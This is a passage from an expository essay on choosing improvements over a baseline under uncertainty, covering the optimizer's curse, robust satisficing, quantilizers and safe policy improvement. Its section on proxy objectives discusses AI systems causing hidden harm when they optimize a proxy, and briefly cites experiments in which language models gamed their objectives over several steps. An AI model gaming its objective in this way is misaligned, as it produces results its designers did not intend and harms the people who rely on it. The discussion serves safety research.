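Smith and Winkler did not conclude that people should stop maximizing. They recommended revising the estimates first, by combining each one with a prior, which is a probability distribution for what an option of this kind is likely to be worth. If the prior is normal with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the measurement error has standard deviation σ, the revised estimate is:

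m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (V − m)

In the example, suppose the chooser's prior for the alternatives has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1. With a measurement error of 2, the fraction is 1/5, so the highest estimate, 12.7, shrinks to 9 + 3.7/5 = 9.74. This is below the baseline's 10, so the maximizer keeps the baseline.

If the prior is right, the curse disappears. The revised estimate is the average true value of all options that would have produced the same measurement, and this average stays the same however the chooser uses it. In a 2026 version of their paper, Mudd and colleagues check this by simulating 10,000 experiments and keeping only those with statistically significant results. Taken at face value, the estimates from these experiments were too high on average. Bayesian estimates made with the same prior that generated the data were not too high on average, whatever the significance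 threshold.

So the curse is a reason not to take the estimates at face value, and a maximizer can accept that and correct them. The correction may lead to a better rule than the ameliorator's. With this prior, a maximizer switches when an estimate exceeds 14, which is lower than the ameliorator's threshold of 15.6 and lets more good alternatives through. An alternative whose estimate only just reaches 15.6 has about a 64 per cent probability of being better than the baseline, rather than the 95 per cent that the ameliorator's rule might suggest, because options worth more than 10 are uncommon under this prior and large errors are not.

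But the reply works only if the chooser has a prior that is roughly right. If the chooser thought that the alternatives' values had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the estimate of 12.7 would shrink only to 10.9, and the chooser would switch to an option worth 9. A chooser who had the spread right but believed that alternatives were worth 11 on average would also switch. Mudd and colleagues note that Bayesian estimates are sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so after selection. To limit the damage from a poor prior, their method lets the amount of shrinkage vary from one experiment to another.

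When there are many similar options, the chooser can estimate the prior from the measurements. Smith and Winkler used a hierarchical model of this kind, as did a paper published the following year. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by that paper's author on a Columbia University statistics blog, looks back on both. In the example, measurement error alone gives the estimates a variance of 4. If the 20 estimates also have a variance of about 4, the chooser can infer that the alternatives hardly differ and shrink every estimate nearly to the common average of 9.

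Twenty estimates are not many for this purpose, though. In about one case in eight, their variance would exceed 5.5 by chance. A maximizer who saw a variance of 5.5 would attribute 1.5 of it to real differences, shrink a best estimate of 12.7 only to just over 10, and therefore switch.

The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best method for estimating a winner's effect accurately differs from the best method for minimising regret. A company choosing among several web designs needs only their ranking, unless it must also decide whether the winner justifies the cost of switching. That is the ameliorator's question, and answering it requires an accurate estimate of the gain.

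The Bayesian reply is thus strongest for decisions that are made in large numbers, such as those in online experiments or drug screening, because past results show how good a typical option is. No such record exists for a new kind of reactor or a constitutional reform, so the reply is weakest there. A chooser who invents a prior for these cases can reach almost any conclusion about the baseline.

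### Requiring less in order to tolerate more error

Info-gap decision theory is a way to choose without a prior. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed it for designers who have a best model but don't know how wrong it is. In *What Makes a Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) turned it into a general norm called "robust satisficing". They recommend that someone saving for retirement ask which plan would provide a million dollars under the widest range of conditions, rather than which investments have the highest expected return. They argue that inventing probabilities for such a question is worse than doing without them.

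Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-gap Decision Theory For Engineering Design*, defines the robustness of a design as the largest error in the model at which the design is still certain to meet a stated requirement. One of his examples is a beam fixed at one end. The designer has a fixed amount of material and an estimate of the load, and can vary the beam's thickness along its length. The shape that minimises the greatest stress is a straight taper towards the free end. Call that minimum stress σ* and the highest stress the designer will allow σ. Ben-Haim's formula for the robustness of the tapered beam can then be written as:

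tolerated error in the load = estimated load × (σ/σ* − 1)

If the designer requires the stress to be no higher than σ*, the tolerated error is zero, so any load above the estimate violates the requirement. If the designer allows 20 per cent more stress, the load can be 20 per cent heavier than the estimate. Every design has this trade-off between performance and robustness, and Ben-Haim concludes that "good" is preferable to "best".

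His theorem supports less than that. It states that an optimal design has no robustness if the designer requires exactly the performance that the model predicts for it. But he proves this from a lemma that applies to every design, good or bad, at its own predicted performance, so the theorem is a warning against relying on predictions. In the beam example, the straight taper is also the most robust shape, whatever stress the designer allows. A designer who wants to keep the stress at σ* under a load 20 per cent heavier can make the same taper about 9.5 per cent thicker throughout, which gives the optimal beam for the heavier load.

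The most robust design sometimes differs from the one with the best predicted outcome. Ben-Haim's example is a vibrating system that a force of limited energy has to move as far as possible in a fixed time. In his units, the best force should move it 1.25 according to the model, and the requirement is at least 0.5. The model may be wrong by an unknown multiple of a term that changes steadily with time. He reports that a force that oscillates more slowly tolerates four times as much error as the optimal one. This appears to be a miscalculation, because his integrals give a tolerated error of about 0.30 for the optimal force and 0.15 for the slower one. The general point still holds, because the force can be shaped so that the uncertain term cancels out. According to the model, such a force will move the system 0.78, which is well short of 1.25 but meets the requirement, and no error of the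 assumed form can change the result.

An ameliorator might set the requirement at the baseline's value, so that robustness measures how wrong the model can be before the change does harm. But if that value is itself a prediction, the baseline has no robustness at that level, while any alternative with a better prediction has some. The rule then always recommends such an alternative over the baseline, however uncertain the alternative is.

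Ben-Haim (2016), in *Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps*, describes a designer who must decide whether to polish a drilled hole in a plate and wants to limit how much the hole concentrates stress at its edge. The model predicts a concentration factor of 2.0 without polishing and 2.9 with it, because polishing leaves the hole slightly off-round. But drilling may leave small blemishes that polishing would remove, so the unpolished hole is more uncertain. The unpolished hole is more robust if the designer's limit on the factor is below 3.3, and the polished hole is more robust if the limit is higher. If polishing is the present practice and the designer requires only that a change do no worse than the predicted 2.9, the rule recommends the riskier, unpolished hole.

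If engineers have instead measured the baseline's value in use and know it exactly, the baseline meets the requirement no matter how large the model's errors are, and the rule never recommends a change. Between these extremes, the ameliorator has to judge how much error is credible, because the theory doesn't specify this.

Robust satisficing does not remove the optimizer's curse either. In the earlier example, all 20 alternatives are equally uncertain, so the one with the highest estimate can tolerate the largest error before falling below 10, and the robust satisficer picks the same alternative as the maximizer. That alternative appears to tolerate an error of 2.7, but picking the highest of 20 estimates has already introduced an average error of 3.7. The rule improves on face-value maximizing only when the alternatives differ in uncertainty. For example, a robust satisficer chooses an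 option with an estimate of 12 and a typical error of 1 over one with an estimate of 13 and a typical error of 4, because the first can tolerate an error twice its typical size and the second only three quarters of its typical size.

Sniedovich makes a more basic objection in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) and in journal articles such as *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012). Info-gap robustness is the radius of the largest ball around the estimate in which every point is acceptable. Mathematicians have used this "radius of stability" since about 1960, and it does not measure how a decision performs outside the ball. Suppose an unknown quantity lies between 0 and 100 and the estimate is 20. Decision A gives acceptable results from 18 to 100, and decision B only from 10 to 30. A has a robustness of 2 and B of 10, so B is the better choice under info-gap theory,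 although A works over 82 per cent of the range and B over 20 per cent.

If the estimate is accurate to within a few units, B is the right choice, and this is how engineers normally use such a measure. But Schwartz and colleagues recommend the method for "radical uncertainty", where the estimate may be little more than a guess. Sniedovich is right that a local analysis can't support their claim to find the decision that works under the widest range of conditions.

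He also argues, in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010), that the method is a simple case of the maximin rule, which compares worst cases. Ben-Haim replies that maximin requires knowing how large the error can be, whereas his method requires knowing what outcome is needed, and that the two can recommend different designs. Both can be right, because the methods can share a mathematical form that people with different information will use differently.

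Mogensen and Thorstad explicitly set info-gap theory aside and examine another form of robust satisficing. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed Robust Decision Making, in which analysts use a computer to simulate each policy in many possible futures and look for policies that do acceptably in most of them. In one such study, Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies and a combination of the two under 1,611 sets of assumptions about the economy and the climate. Robust Decision Making is not local, so Sniedovich's objection does not apply to it.

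A different difficulty is that analysts have to count futures to say that a policy works in "more" of them than another, and counting them equally looks very much like treating them as equally likely. If an analyst split one future with high oil prices into ten slightly different ones, a policy suited to high oil prices would seem more robust. Mogensen and Thorstad consider whether defenders can avoid this by counting probability distributions instead of futures and denying that any one distribution is the true one. They think this might work, but find the objection harder to evade when analysts count futures, since exactly one future will happen.

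Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why anyone should count the cases in which a policy is good enough rather than those in which it is the best. They treat each probability distribution that the evidence allows as a voter. If 60 per cent of voters prefer a mixture of taxes and subsidies and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone, the mixture wins. But if there are two versions of the mixture and its supporters divide equally between them, the tax wins with 40 per cent. Letting each voter approve every acceptable policy prevents this, if "acceptable" means meeting a fixed threshold. RAND's analysts usually compare each policy with the best one available in each future, so adding a policy can change which of the others count as acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold.

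The baseline's value has the property Mogensen and Thorstad want, because whether a policy would beat the present one in a given future doesn't depend on which other policies are on the list. This is a limited advantage of judging changes against the baseline, since they add that voting methods without any threshold may be better still. They also point out that robust satisficing has too short a record in long-term policy to show that it works in practice.

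### When the objective itself is wrong

All of these methods assume that the chooser is estimating the right quantity, but designers can often measure only a proxy objective, which leaves out something they care about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system designed to make money on the stock market without regard to whether it causes a crash. More data on profits would not help, because the estimates of profit may already be perfectly accurate.

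*Embedded Agency* (2019) connects this problem with the optimizer's curse and distinguishes several ways selecting for a proxy can go wrong. Ordinary statistical error, as in the curse, appears even with mild selection. Stronger selection may reach extreme cases in which the proxy no longer correlates with the real goal, and the strongest may involve other agents who manipulate the measure. If this order is right, selecting less strongly avoids the worst failures without requiring knowledge of what the proxy leaves out.

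Jessica Taylor proposed a precise way to do this in the 2015 paper that MIRI was announcing. Her "quantilizer" starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as those of experienced human operators. It ranks the actions by the proxy objective, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to how often the operators take it. It imitates the operators when q = 1 and becomes a maximizer as q approaches 0. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a version of the definition that also covers ties at the cut-off.

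The advantage of this procedure is a bound on hidden harm. Let P(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution, and h(a) the harm it does that the proxy leaves out, which must not be negative. Since the quantilizer only discards actions and rescales the rest, it takes action a with probability at most P(a)/q. Its expected harm is therefore:

Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ Σ [P(a)/q] h(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

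Here Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. Suppose one in 10,000 of the operators' actions would cause a disaster. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes such an action with a probability of at most 1 per cent. A maximizer might take such an action every time if these actions score well on the proxy.

The bound limits harm but doesn't guarantee an improvement over the operators, who are the baseline. To guarantee one, the gain on the proxy has to exceed the largest increase in harm the bound allows, which is (1/q − 1) times the operators' average harm. Suppose the operators' scores on the proxy follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, and their hidden harm averages 1 in the same units.

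| Fraction q | Average gain on the proxy | Largest possible increase in harm | Guaranteed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 14.0 | 4 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 17.5 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 0.01 | 26.7 | 99 | none |

Moderate selection gives the best guarantee in this example, and stronger selection removes it. To choose q this way, the designer must estimate the operators' average hidden harm. This is easier than listing everything that could go wrong, because it concerns a system already in use. However, records will not show harms that are very rare or slow to appear.

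The bound weakens quickly if the system quantilizes each step of a task separately. With q = 0.1, a particular sequence of three actions can become up to 1,000 times as likely as it was among the operators. Quantilizing over complete plans keeps the factor at 10, but requires a trusted distribution over plans. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from. People's past behaviour is an obvious source for tasks they already perform, even if it was never entirely safe, but there may be no source for a task that nobody has performed.

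A more recent assessment, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), expects that limiting the amount of optimization would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because the limits would restrict all of a system's planning, harmless or not. It is more favourable to shortening the period over which a system optimizes, and cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this prevented language models from gaming their objective over several steps. However, the performance lost by quantilizing depends on the trusted distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 loses little if one in ten of the operators' actions is about as good as anyone needs, but it can hardly provide results that no operator has ever achieved.

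Aspiration-based agents limit optimization in another way, by giving the system a target to meet instead of a quantity to raise. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), the mathematician Jobst Heitzig and his colleagues consider systems with several measures of performance and an acceptable range for their expected totals. At each step the system picks an action and revises its targets for later steps to keep the expected totals within that range. Usually many policies meet the target, so the designer can choose a cautious one, such as one that stays close to familiar behaviour.

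If the designer sets the target slightly above the baseline's performance, such an agent becomes a kind of ameliorator. But it could still reach a modest target in a harmful way. A hospital that has to reduce its average waiting time from 60 minutes to 50 could do so by hiring another nurse or by turning away the patients who take longest to treat. Protection against such harm comes mainly from the second criterion, the preference for familiar behaviour, which would count against turning patients away if the hospital had never done so before. The agent also meets the target only in expectation and according to its model, so an error in the model can still leave the hospital worse off than before.

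## Theory: methods that guarantee an improvement on the baseline

Computer scientists and control engineers have developed methods that provably produce a new policy at least as good as the baseline. The oldest proofs assume the designer knows exactly how well the baseline does in every situation. Later methods tolerate errors in that knowledge, but they allow only small changes to the baseline or need a lot of computation.

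### Improving one decision at a time

Most of these methods describe the system as a Markov decision process. At each step, the policy chooses an action a in the current state s, and the system yields a reward and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A reward that arrives t steps later counts γᵗ times as much, where the discount γ is a little below 1. The value V_π(s) is the expected total discounted reward from following policy π starting in state s.

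Suppose a factory has a machine that is either good or worn. A good machine earns 10 a week and has an even chance of being worn by the next week. A worn machine earns 4 a week and stays worn until the factory services it. Servicing takes a week, during which the machine earns nothing, and makes it good again. The baseline is never to service it. With γ = 0.9, a worn machine is then worth 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 and a good one about 50.9. Servicing a worn machine once and then returning to the baseline is worth 0.9 × 50.9, or 45.8. Researchers call the difference of 5.8 the "advantage" of servicing, written A_π(s, a).

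The policy improvement theorem guarantees that a new policy does at least as well as the baseline from every state if it never takes an action with a negative advantage. The proof replaces the baseline one step at a time. Following the new policy for one step and the baseline afterwards can't lower the value, because the advantage of that step is zero or more. The same is true of replacing each later step, whatever state the earlier steps led to. As more steps are replaced, discounting shrinks the contribution of the remaining baseline steps towards zero, so the value approaches that of the new policy.

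Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove a lemma that gives the exact size of the gain. With values written as discounted totals, it is:

V_π′(s) − V_π(s) = E[Σₜ γᵗ A_π(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here π′ is the new policy, and sₜ and aₜ are the states and actions that arise under it. If the factory services the machine every time it wears out, the value of a worn machine rises from 40 to 62.1. This increase of 22.1 is much larger than 5.8 because the factory gains the advantage every time it services the machine.

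To use the theorem, the factory must know the baseline's values and the immediate effects of each action, but not the value of any other policy. Policy iteration repeats the step, with the improved policy as the next baseline. If the process is finite and the factory knows it exactly, the repetition ends at an optimal policy. An ameliorator can stop after any round and keep the gains so far.

Large problems have too many states to calculate a value for each one. In the 1990s, the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas and his colleagues developed "rollout", a method named after a backgammon technique, to apply the theorem only to states that actually arise. At each decision, rollout simulates every available action, uses the existing heuristic for all later decisions, and picks the action with the best total.

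Suppose a driver has to visit three villages on one road, 2 km east, 6 km east and 3 km west of the depot, and always goes to the nearest village not yet visited. The driver visits the two eastern villages and then the western one, travelling 2 + 4 + 9 = 15 km. Rollout tries each village as the first stop and completes the route with the nearest-village rule. Starting with either eastern village gives 15 km, but starting with the western one gives 3 + 5 + 4 = 12 km, so the driver goes west first. Rollout then repeats the comparison for the two remaining villages. The 12 km route happens to be the shortest possible, but rollout guarantees only that the route is no longer than the one given by the nearest-village rule.

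The guarantee requires that a heuristic, when started from the second stop of one of its own routes, produce the rest of the same route. The nearest-village rule meets this condition if it breaks ties consistently. For heuristics that don't meet it, Bertsekas's "fortified" version stores the best complete route found so far and replaces it only when it finds a better one.

If chance affects the outcome, rollout has to simulate each action repeatedly and compare the averages. *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* (2016) points out that a policy needs these estimates only in the states it visits, so the designer can run enough simulations from each of those states to make the estimates as accurate as an improvement requires. This still depends on the simulator being right.

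### Controllers that need only a better plan

Control engineers have a similar method for systems such as chemical plants. In model predictive control, a computer plans the next several control actions, carries out the first, measures the system's state and plans again. Such a controller is stable if it brings the system to a target state and keeps it nearby. The standard proofs of stability assume that the computer finds the optimal plan every time. For nonlinear systems, the computer may have a fraction of a second to solve a problem with many local optima, so it isn't guaranteed to find the optimal plan.

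"Suboptimal Model Predictive Control (Feasibility Implies Stability)" (Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings, 1999) proved that a controller can bring a system to its target without finding the optimal plan. Suppose the current plan has a predicted cost of 100, and its first step costs 12. After carrying out that step, the controller can keep the rest of the plan and add one more step at the end. In a suitably designed controller, this shifted plan costs at most 88. The controller then searches for a cheaper plan until time runs out, and uses the shifted plan if it finds none. Either way, the predicted cost keeps falling until the system reaches the target.

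The proof has several conditions:

- The computer must start with a feasible plan, meaning one that respects all the limits on the system, such as a maximum temperature.
- The plan must end in a region around the target where a simple controller is already known to work, so that the extra step is always available.
- Each new plan must lower the cost by at least an amount that depends on how far the system is from the target.
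- Close to the target, the planned actions must be small. Otherwise the controller could make a large and pointless excursion from the target while its predicted cost kept falling.

The basic result also assumes an accurate model and no disturbances, but in 2011 Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright gave conditions under which suboptimal controllers tolerate small disturbances.

Stability alone doesn't guarantee an improvement on the baseline, but a small additional condition does. Each plan's cost must be no higher than the previous plan's cost minus the cost of the step just taken. The total cost of the steps then can't exceed what the first plan predicted. If an engineer takes that first plan from the existing controller, the new system will cost no more to run than the existing controller, as long as the model is accurate. The shifted plan, like the stored route in fortified rollout, gives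 the computer a fallback at least as good as before when its search finds nothing better.

### When the values are only estimates

In the factory example, suppose that a worn machine earns 7 a week instead of 4. The better policy is then never to service it, which makes a worn machine worth 70 and a good one about 75.5. If the manager overestimates the value of a good machine by 3, servicing a worn one appears to be worth 70.6, so the manager adopts that policy. Under it, a worn machine is worth only 62.1. The error of 3 causes a loss of almost 8 because the manager repeats the mistake every time the machine wears out.

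Kakade and Langford cite a general limit on this loss. If no estimated value is wrong by more than ε, switching to the actions that look best lowers the value of any state by at most 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 18ε when γ = 0.9 and 198ε when γ = 0.99. Errors in the estimates therefore weaken the theorem's guarantee from no loss to a limited loss, and for systems that run for a long time the limit is often too high to be useful.

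Their remedy, conservative policy iteration, is to switch only partly. At each decision, the system follows the new policy π′ with a small probability α and the old policy π otherwise. Let Ā be the average advantage of the new policy's actions over the states that the old policy visits, and let ε now be the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any one state. Then:

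gain ≥ [α/(1 − γ)] × [Ā − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1 − α))]

The first term is what the new policy would gain if the system went on visiting the same states. The second accounts for the possibility that the new policy leads the system into states where its actions are worse. For small α, the first term grows in proportion to α and the second in proportion to α², so if Ā is positive, a mixture with a small enough α guarantees a gain. *Safe Policy Iteration*, which develops the method further, explains that this works because estimates made under the old policy remain informative about a new one as long as the two visit similar states.

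The guaranteed gains are very small, however. With γ = 0.9, an average advantage of 1 and a largest advantage of 2, a complete switch to the new policy would gain 10 if the system kept visiting the same states, but the bound allows a loss of up to 26. The largest guaranteed gain is only 0.08, which comes from following the new policy about 1.7 per cent of the time. Above 3.7 per cent, no gain is guaranteed.

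The full algorithm repeats this in rounds. In each round, a learning program produces a new policy whose average advantage is within some margin of the largest possible, and the algorithm estimates that advantage from fresh trials. It stops if the estimate is too small to trust and otherwise mixes in a little of the new policy. With a chosen probability 1 − δ, every round brings an improvement. If values lie between 0 and 1 and the margin is 0.1, the algorithm stops within 7,200 rounds, but it guarantees a gain of only about 0.00014 per round. In 2015, John Schulman and his colleagues based trust region policy optimization, a widely used learning algorithm, on a version of this bound. They let it take larger steps than the bound permits because the permitted steps would have been very small.

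Kakade and Langford's guarantee applies to average performance over the states in which the designer restarts the system, whereas an ameliorator cares about performance from the system's usual starting state. Their method uses restarts in a wide variety of states, which are easy in a simulator but mostly impossible in a hospital. The variety matters because a policy that rarely reaches some states yields little information about them. In one of their examples, a program moves along a chain of 50 states, and two of its three actions lead away from the goal, so a program choosing at random would need about 10¹⁵ steps to get there. Restarts avoid this problem, but Kakade and Langford acknowledge that it is not generally possible to improve both the average and the performance from the usual starting state at every update. Restarting only from the usual starting state would make the guarantee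 apply to it, but the algorithm might then stop early with a poor policy.

Large systems add another source of error because they approximate values, for example with a neural network, instead of storing them in a table with an entry for every state. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), this can cause a policy to oscillate or diverge even with unlimited data. The same paper reports that conservative policy iteration and its extension, safe policy iteration, still had no version for such systems that kept the guarantee for each step. Kakade and Langford's proof does allow approximate values, but only if their average error is small and the algorithm can check each proposal with fresh trials. *A Fast and Reliable Policy Improvement Algorithm* notes that both its method and conservative policy iteration may fail to find any improvement when the errors are very large.

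### Applying the same model error to both policies

Often the designer has only records of the baseline in use and no opportunity for fresh trials. Petrik and colleagues designed their method of maximizing the smallest gain over the baseline for this case. They build a model from the records, with a limit on how wrong it can be for each state and action. If ρ(π, ξ) is the total that policy π would earn in ξ, one of the versions of the system that these limits allow, and π_B is the baseline, the method looks for the policy that achieves:

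max over π of min over ξ of [ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_B, ξ)]

Using the same ξ in both terms is important because it compares the new policy and the baseline under the same assumptions about the system. The usual test adopts the new policy only if its worst case is higher than the baseline's best case, and these two cases may rest on contradictory assumptions. A shipping company that compared a new route in a stormy year with its present route in a calm year would seldom change routes, although both routes would have the same weather in any given year. Even the baseline can fail this test when compared with itself, because its worst case can be lower than its best case.

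In one of Petrik and colleagues' examples, the new policy makes a better choice than the baseline in a state where the model is accurate. Both policies then go on to the same uncertain state, where they act identically. The new policy earns 11 if things go well there and −9 if they go badly, while the baseline earns 10 or −10. The new policy is better by 1 in either case, but the usual test rejects it because the test compares the new policy's −9 with the baseline's 10.

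*Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) studies methods that avoid part of this problem by assuming that long use has revealed exactly how much the baseline earns. Most of these methods compare the new policy's worst case with that known figure. This test is less strict, but it can still waste information. If the designer in the last example knows that the baseline earns 10, things must be going well in the uncertain state, so the new policy must earn 11. The test would still reject the new policy, because its worst case of −9 is below 10.

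In another of Petrik and colleagues' examples, there are two possible versions of the system and two available changes to the baseline.

| Policy | Earns in version 1 | Earns in version 2 | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Change A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Change B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A or B, by the toss of a coin | 2.5 | 1.5 | ½ |

Change A helps only in version 1 and change B only in version 2, so neither guarantees a gain. Tossing a coin between them gains ½ on average in both versions. Petrik and colleagues conclude that the search has to include policies that choose at random, since without them the best guaranteed gain can be zero even when a positive one is achievable. Tossing a coin hedges against not knowing which version is true, just as Manski's planner hedges by dividing patients between two treatments. The gain is guaranteed only on average, so someone who makes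 the decision once has an even chance of picking the change that does nothing. Either change alone is already safe in Petrik and colleagues' sense, since neither ever earns less than the baseline.

They also limit how far the resulting policy can fall short of the optimal one:

shortfall ≤ the smaller of [2γR/(1 − γ)²] × (e* + e_B) and the baseline's own shortfall

R is the largest possible reward or loss in one step. e* is the average model error in the states that the optimal policy visits, and e_B is the average in the states that the baseline visits. If a designer instead picks the policy that scores best in the model, the corresponding bound depends on the largest error in any state, including states that no sensible policy would enter.

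The first part of the bound is rarely informative in practice. With γ = 0.95, R = 1 and average errors of 0.1, it is 152, although no two policies in such a system can differ in return by more than 40. Even in a system with 10 states and 4 actions, limiting every error to 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence requires about 2,700 observations of each action in each state, by Petrik and colleagues' formula. Usually, then, only the second part is informative, and it follows directly from the policy being safe.

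Comparing policies this way is computationally hard. To find the worst case for a single policy, a computer can work through the states one at a time and assume the least favourable probabilities in each. It can't do this for the difference between two policies, because an assumption that lowers the new policy's earnings may lower the baseline's by more. Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, even when the task is only to check the guaranteed gain of one given policy. This means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. So although the designer needs to know less to aim for a guaranteed improvement, finding one can take more computation than finding the optimum of the estimated model, which standard methods do quickly.

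The problem becomes easy when the model is exact for every action that the baseline takes, because the baseline's earnings are then the same in every version. Petrik and colleagues assume this in their approximate algorithm, which sets the model error to zero for the baseline's actions, leaves it in place for all others, and solves the easier problem. They argue that most records come from the baseline, so its effects are well known, and that any remaining errors tend to affect both policies alike.

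This defence is weakest in states that the baseline rarely visits. A new policy may often lead the system into such a state and then follow the baseline's action there. The algorithm treats the effects of that action as certain, even though the records contain few examples of it in that state. The proof of safety covers the exact solution and does not extend to this case. The later approach of baseline bootstrapping also keeps to the baseline's choices where data are scarce.

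Petrik and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated problems. The first models customers using a website, with 36 states and a baseline that ignores how satisfied the customer is. Over 40 runs, the algorithm reliably produced safe policies, and it improved on the baseline far more than the stricter methods when data were scarce. Maximizing within the estimated model sometimes did much worse than the baseline. The samples came from a policy that acted at random, not from the baseline, so the test didn't reproduce the situation that is supposed to justify the algorithm's assumption. The second problem is buying and selling electricity with a battery, where the physics is well understood and only the price movements are uncertain. The algorithm also did best in most of these cases, but the averages come from only five runs.

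Chow and colleagues describe a general trade-off between computing time and caution. Their fastest method subtracts a penalty from the reward of every action in proportion to the model error, then maximizes as usual. With γ = 0.9, a largest reward of 1 and an error of 0.1, the penalty is 0.9, which cancels nearly all of the reward. A method that computes the worst case for each policy takes longer, but it finds a safe new policy whenever the fastest method does, and sometimes when the fastest method can only return the baseline.

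### The price of staying near the baseline while learning

When records aren't enough, someone has to try the alternatives, and some will be worse than the baseline. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) works out how much a learner gives up by keeping the losses within a limit. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of that option. The paper's example is a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to let its revenue fall more than 10 per cent below the current level at any time.

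Let μ₀ be the average reward of the current option and α the share of it that the company will accept losing. After every round t, the expected rewards of the options chosen so far must add up to at least (1 − α)μ₀t. Each round with the current option adds αμ₀ to the margin above this minimum, and the learner can try another option only when the margin covers the possible shortfall. If μ₀ is 0.5 and α is 0.1, each round with the current option adds 0.05. An untried option might earn nothing, which would use up 0.45, so the learner has to play the current option nine times before its first trial. Later trials use less of the margin as the learner finds out that some of the options are not so bad.

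With α = 0, using the current option would add nothing to the budget, so the learner could never try anything that might be worse. A learner that must never fall below the baseline therefore cannot learn by trial unless it already has evidence that an alternative is better.

The simplest way to meet the constraint is to save up the whole budget first and then experiment freely. Wu and colleagues show that this can multiply the learner's regret, measured against always choosing the best option, by a factor of about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example. Their own algorithm alternates between saving and experimenting, and the constraint only adds to the regret:

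regret with K alternatives over n rounds: of order √(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

L is a factor that grows very slowly with n. The first term is the regret of an ordinary learner, and the second is the regret that the constraint adds. Halving α doubles the second term, but its share of the total shrinks as n increases. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, even if the constraint applies only at the end of the last round.

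The guarantee causes less extra loss when the baseline is close to the best option, because playing the baseline then loses little. A good baseline makes improvements harder to find, as the arithmetic of picking designs at random showed, but it reduces the loss from looking for them. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) finds the same for problems in which the best option varies with circumstances, such as the type of customer. Its algorithm falls back on the baseline only a finite number of times, so the total extra loss doesn't grow with time.

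In Wu and colleagues' simulations, the current option earned 0.5 on average, one alternative 0.6 and three others 0.4. With a permitted loss of 10 per cent, their algorithm eventually did nearly as well as one with no constraint. An older algorithm that had to meet the constraint only by the end had less regret, but it violated the constraint in the early rounds. If an adversary rather than chance determined the rewards, the regret added by the constraint would rise to the order of 1/(αμ₀)² for their algorithm, and they leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this.

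How much protection the constraint gives depends on which rewards it applies to. Wu and colleagues' version applies to the running total, so a hospital that had given 900 patients the standard treatment could give the next 100 something useless and still achieve 90 per cent of the standard result overall. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule under which the expected reward in every round must be at least 1 − α times the baseline's, which would protect each patient separately. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) keeps the running total but applies the limit to the rewards the learner actually receives. This would suit a company that has to pay its bills from actual revenue, even in an unlucky month.

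### Changes that keep the support of everyone who wanted more

All of these guarantees concern an average that the designer chooses. The people affected by a change may disagree about how likely different outcomes are and how much risk to accept. In *How to Make an Action Better*, Pease and Whitmeyer (2024) consider an option a, an alternative b, and a proposed replacement â for a, each of which pays a known amount of money in each possible state of the world. They ask when everyone who prefers a to b must also prefer â to b, whatever their beliefs and however much they dislike risk.

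The theorem gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient. First, â must pay more than b in every state where a pays more than b. Second, â must pay at least as much in every state as some fixed blend of a and b, such as 40 per cent of a's payment plus 60 per cent of b's.

If b is the baseline and a is a reform, the theorem gives a reason to go part of the way from b to a. Suppose a farming scheme pays 5 every year, and a reform would pay 12 in wet years and 1 in dry ones. A half reform that pays 8.5 in wet years and 3 in dry ones meets both conditions. A cautious farmer whose utility is the square root of income prefers the full reform to the baseline if the chance of a wet year is at least about 50 per cent, but prefers the half reform to the baseline if it is at least about 43 per cent. A farmer who cares only about average income prefers both reforms to the baseline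 from about 36 per cent. So every farmer who would support the full reform would also support the half reform, as would some who would reject the full one.

This fails for people who enjoy risk. A farmer whose utility is the square of income would support the full reform from a probability of about 17 per cent, but the half reform only from 25. Without assuming that people dislike risk, Pease and Whitmeyer find that they need a much stronger second condition, which requires â to pay at least as much as a in every state, or at least as much as b in every state. The payments also have to blend in the right way, but in practice half of a reform may bring much less than half of its effect, or none if the reform is building a bridge.

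In Pease and Whitmeyer's examples of trade and insurance, a is the existing contract and b is having no contract. The theorem identifies new contracts that everyone who accepts the existing one would still accept rather than have no contract. It is easy to misread as a result about improving the status quo, but it doesn't imply that anyone likes the new contract better than the existing one. Pease and Whitmeyer note that such a contract may expose a fully insured customer to more risk, which would leave a customer who dislikes risk worse off unless the price fell enough to compensate.

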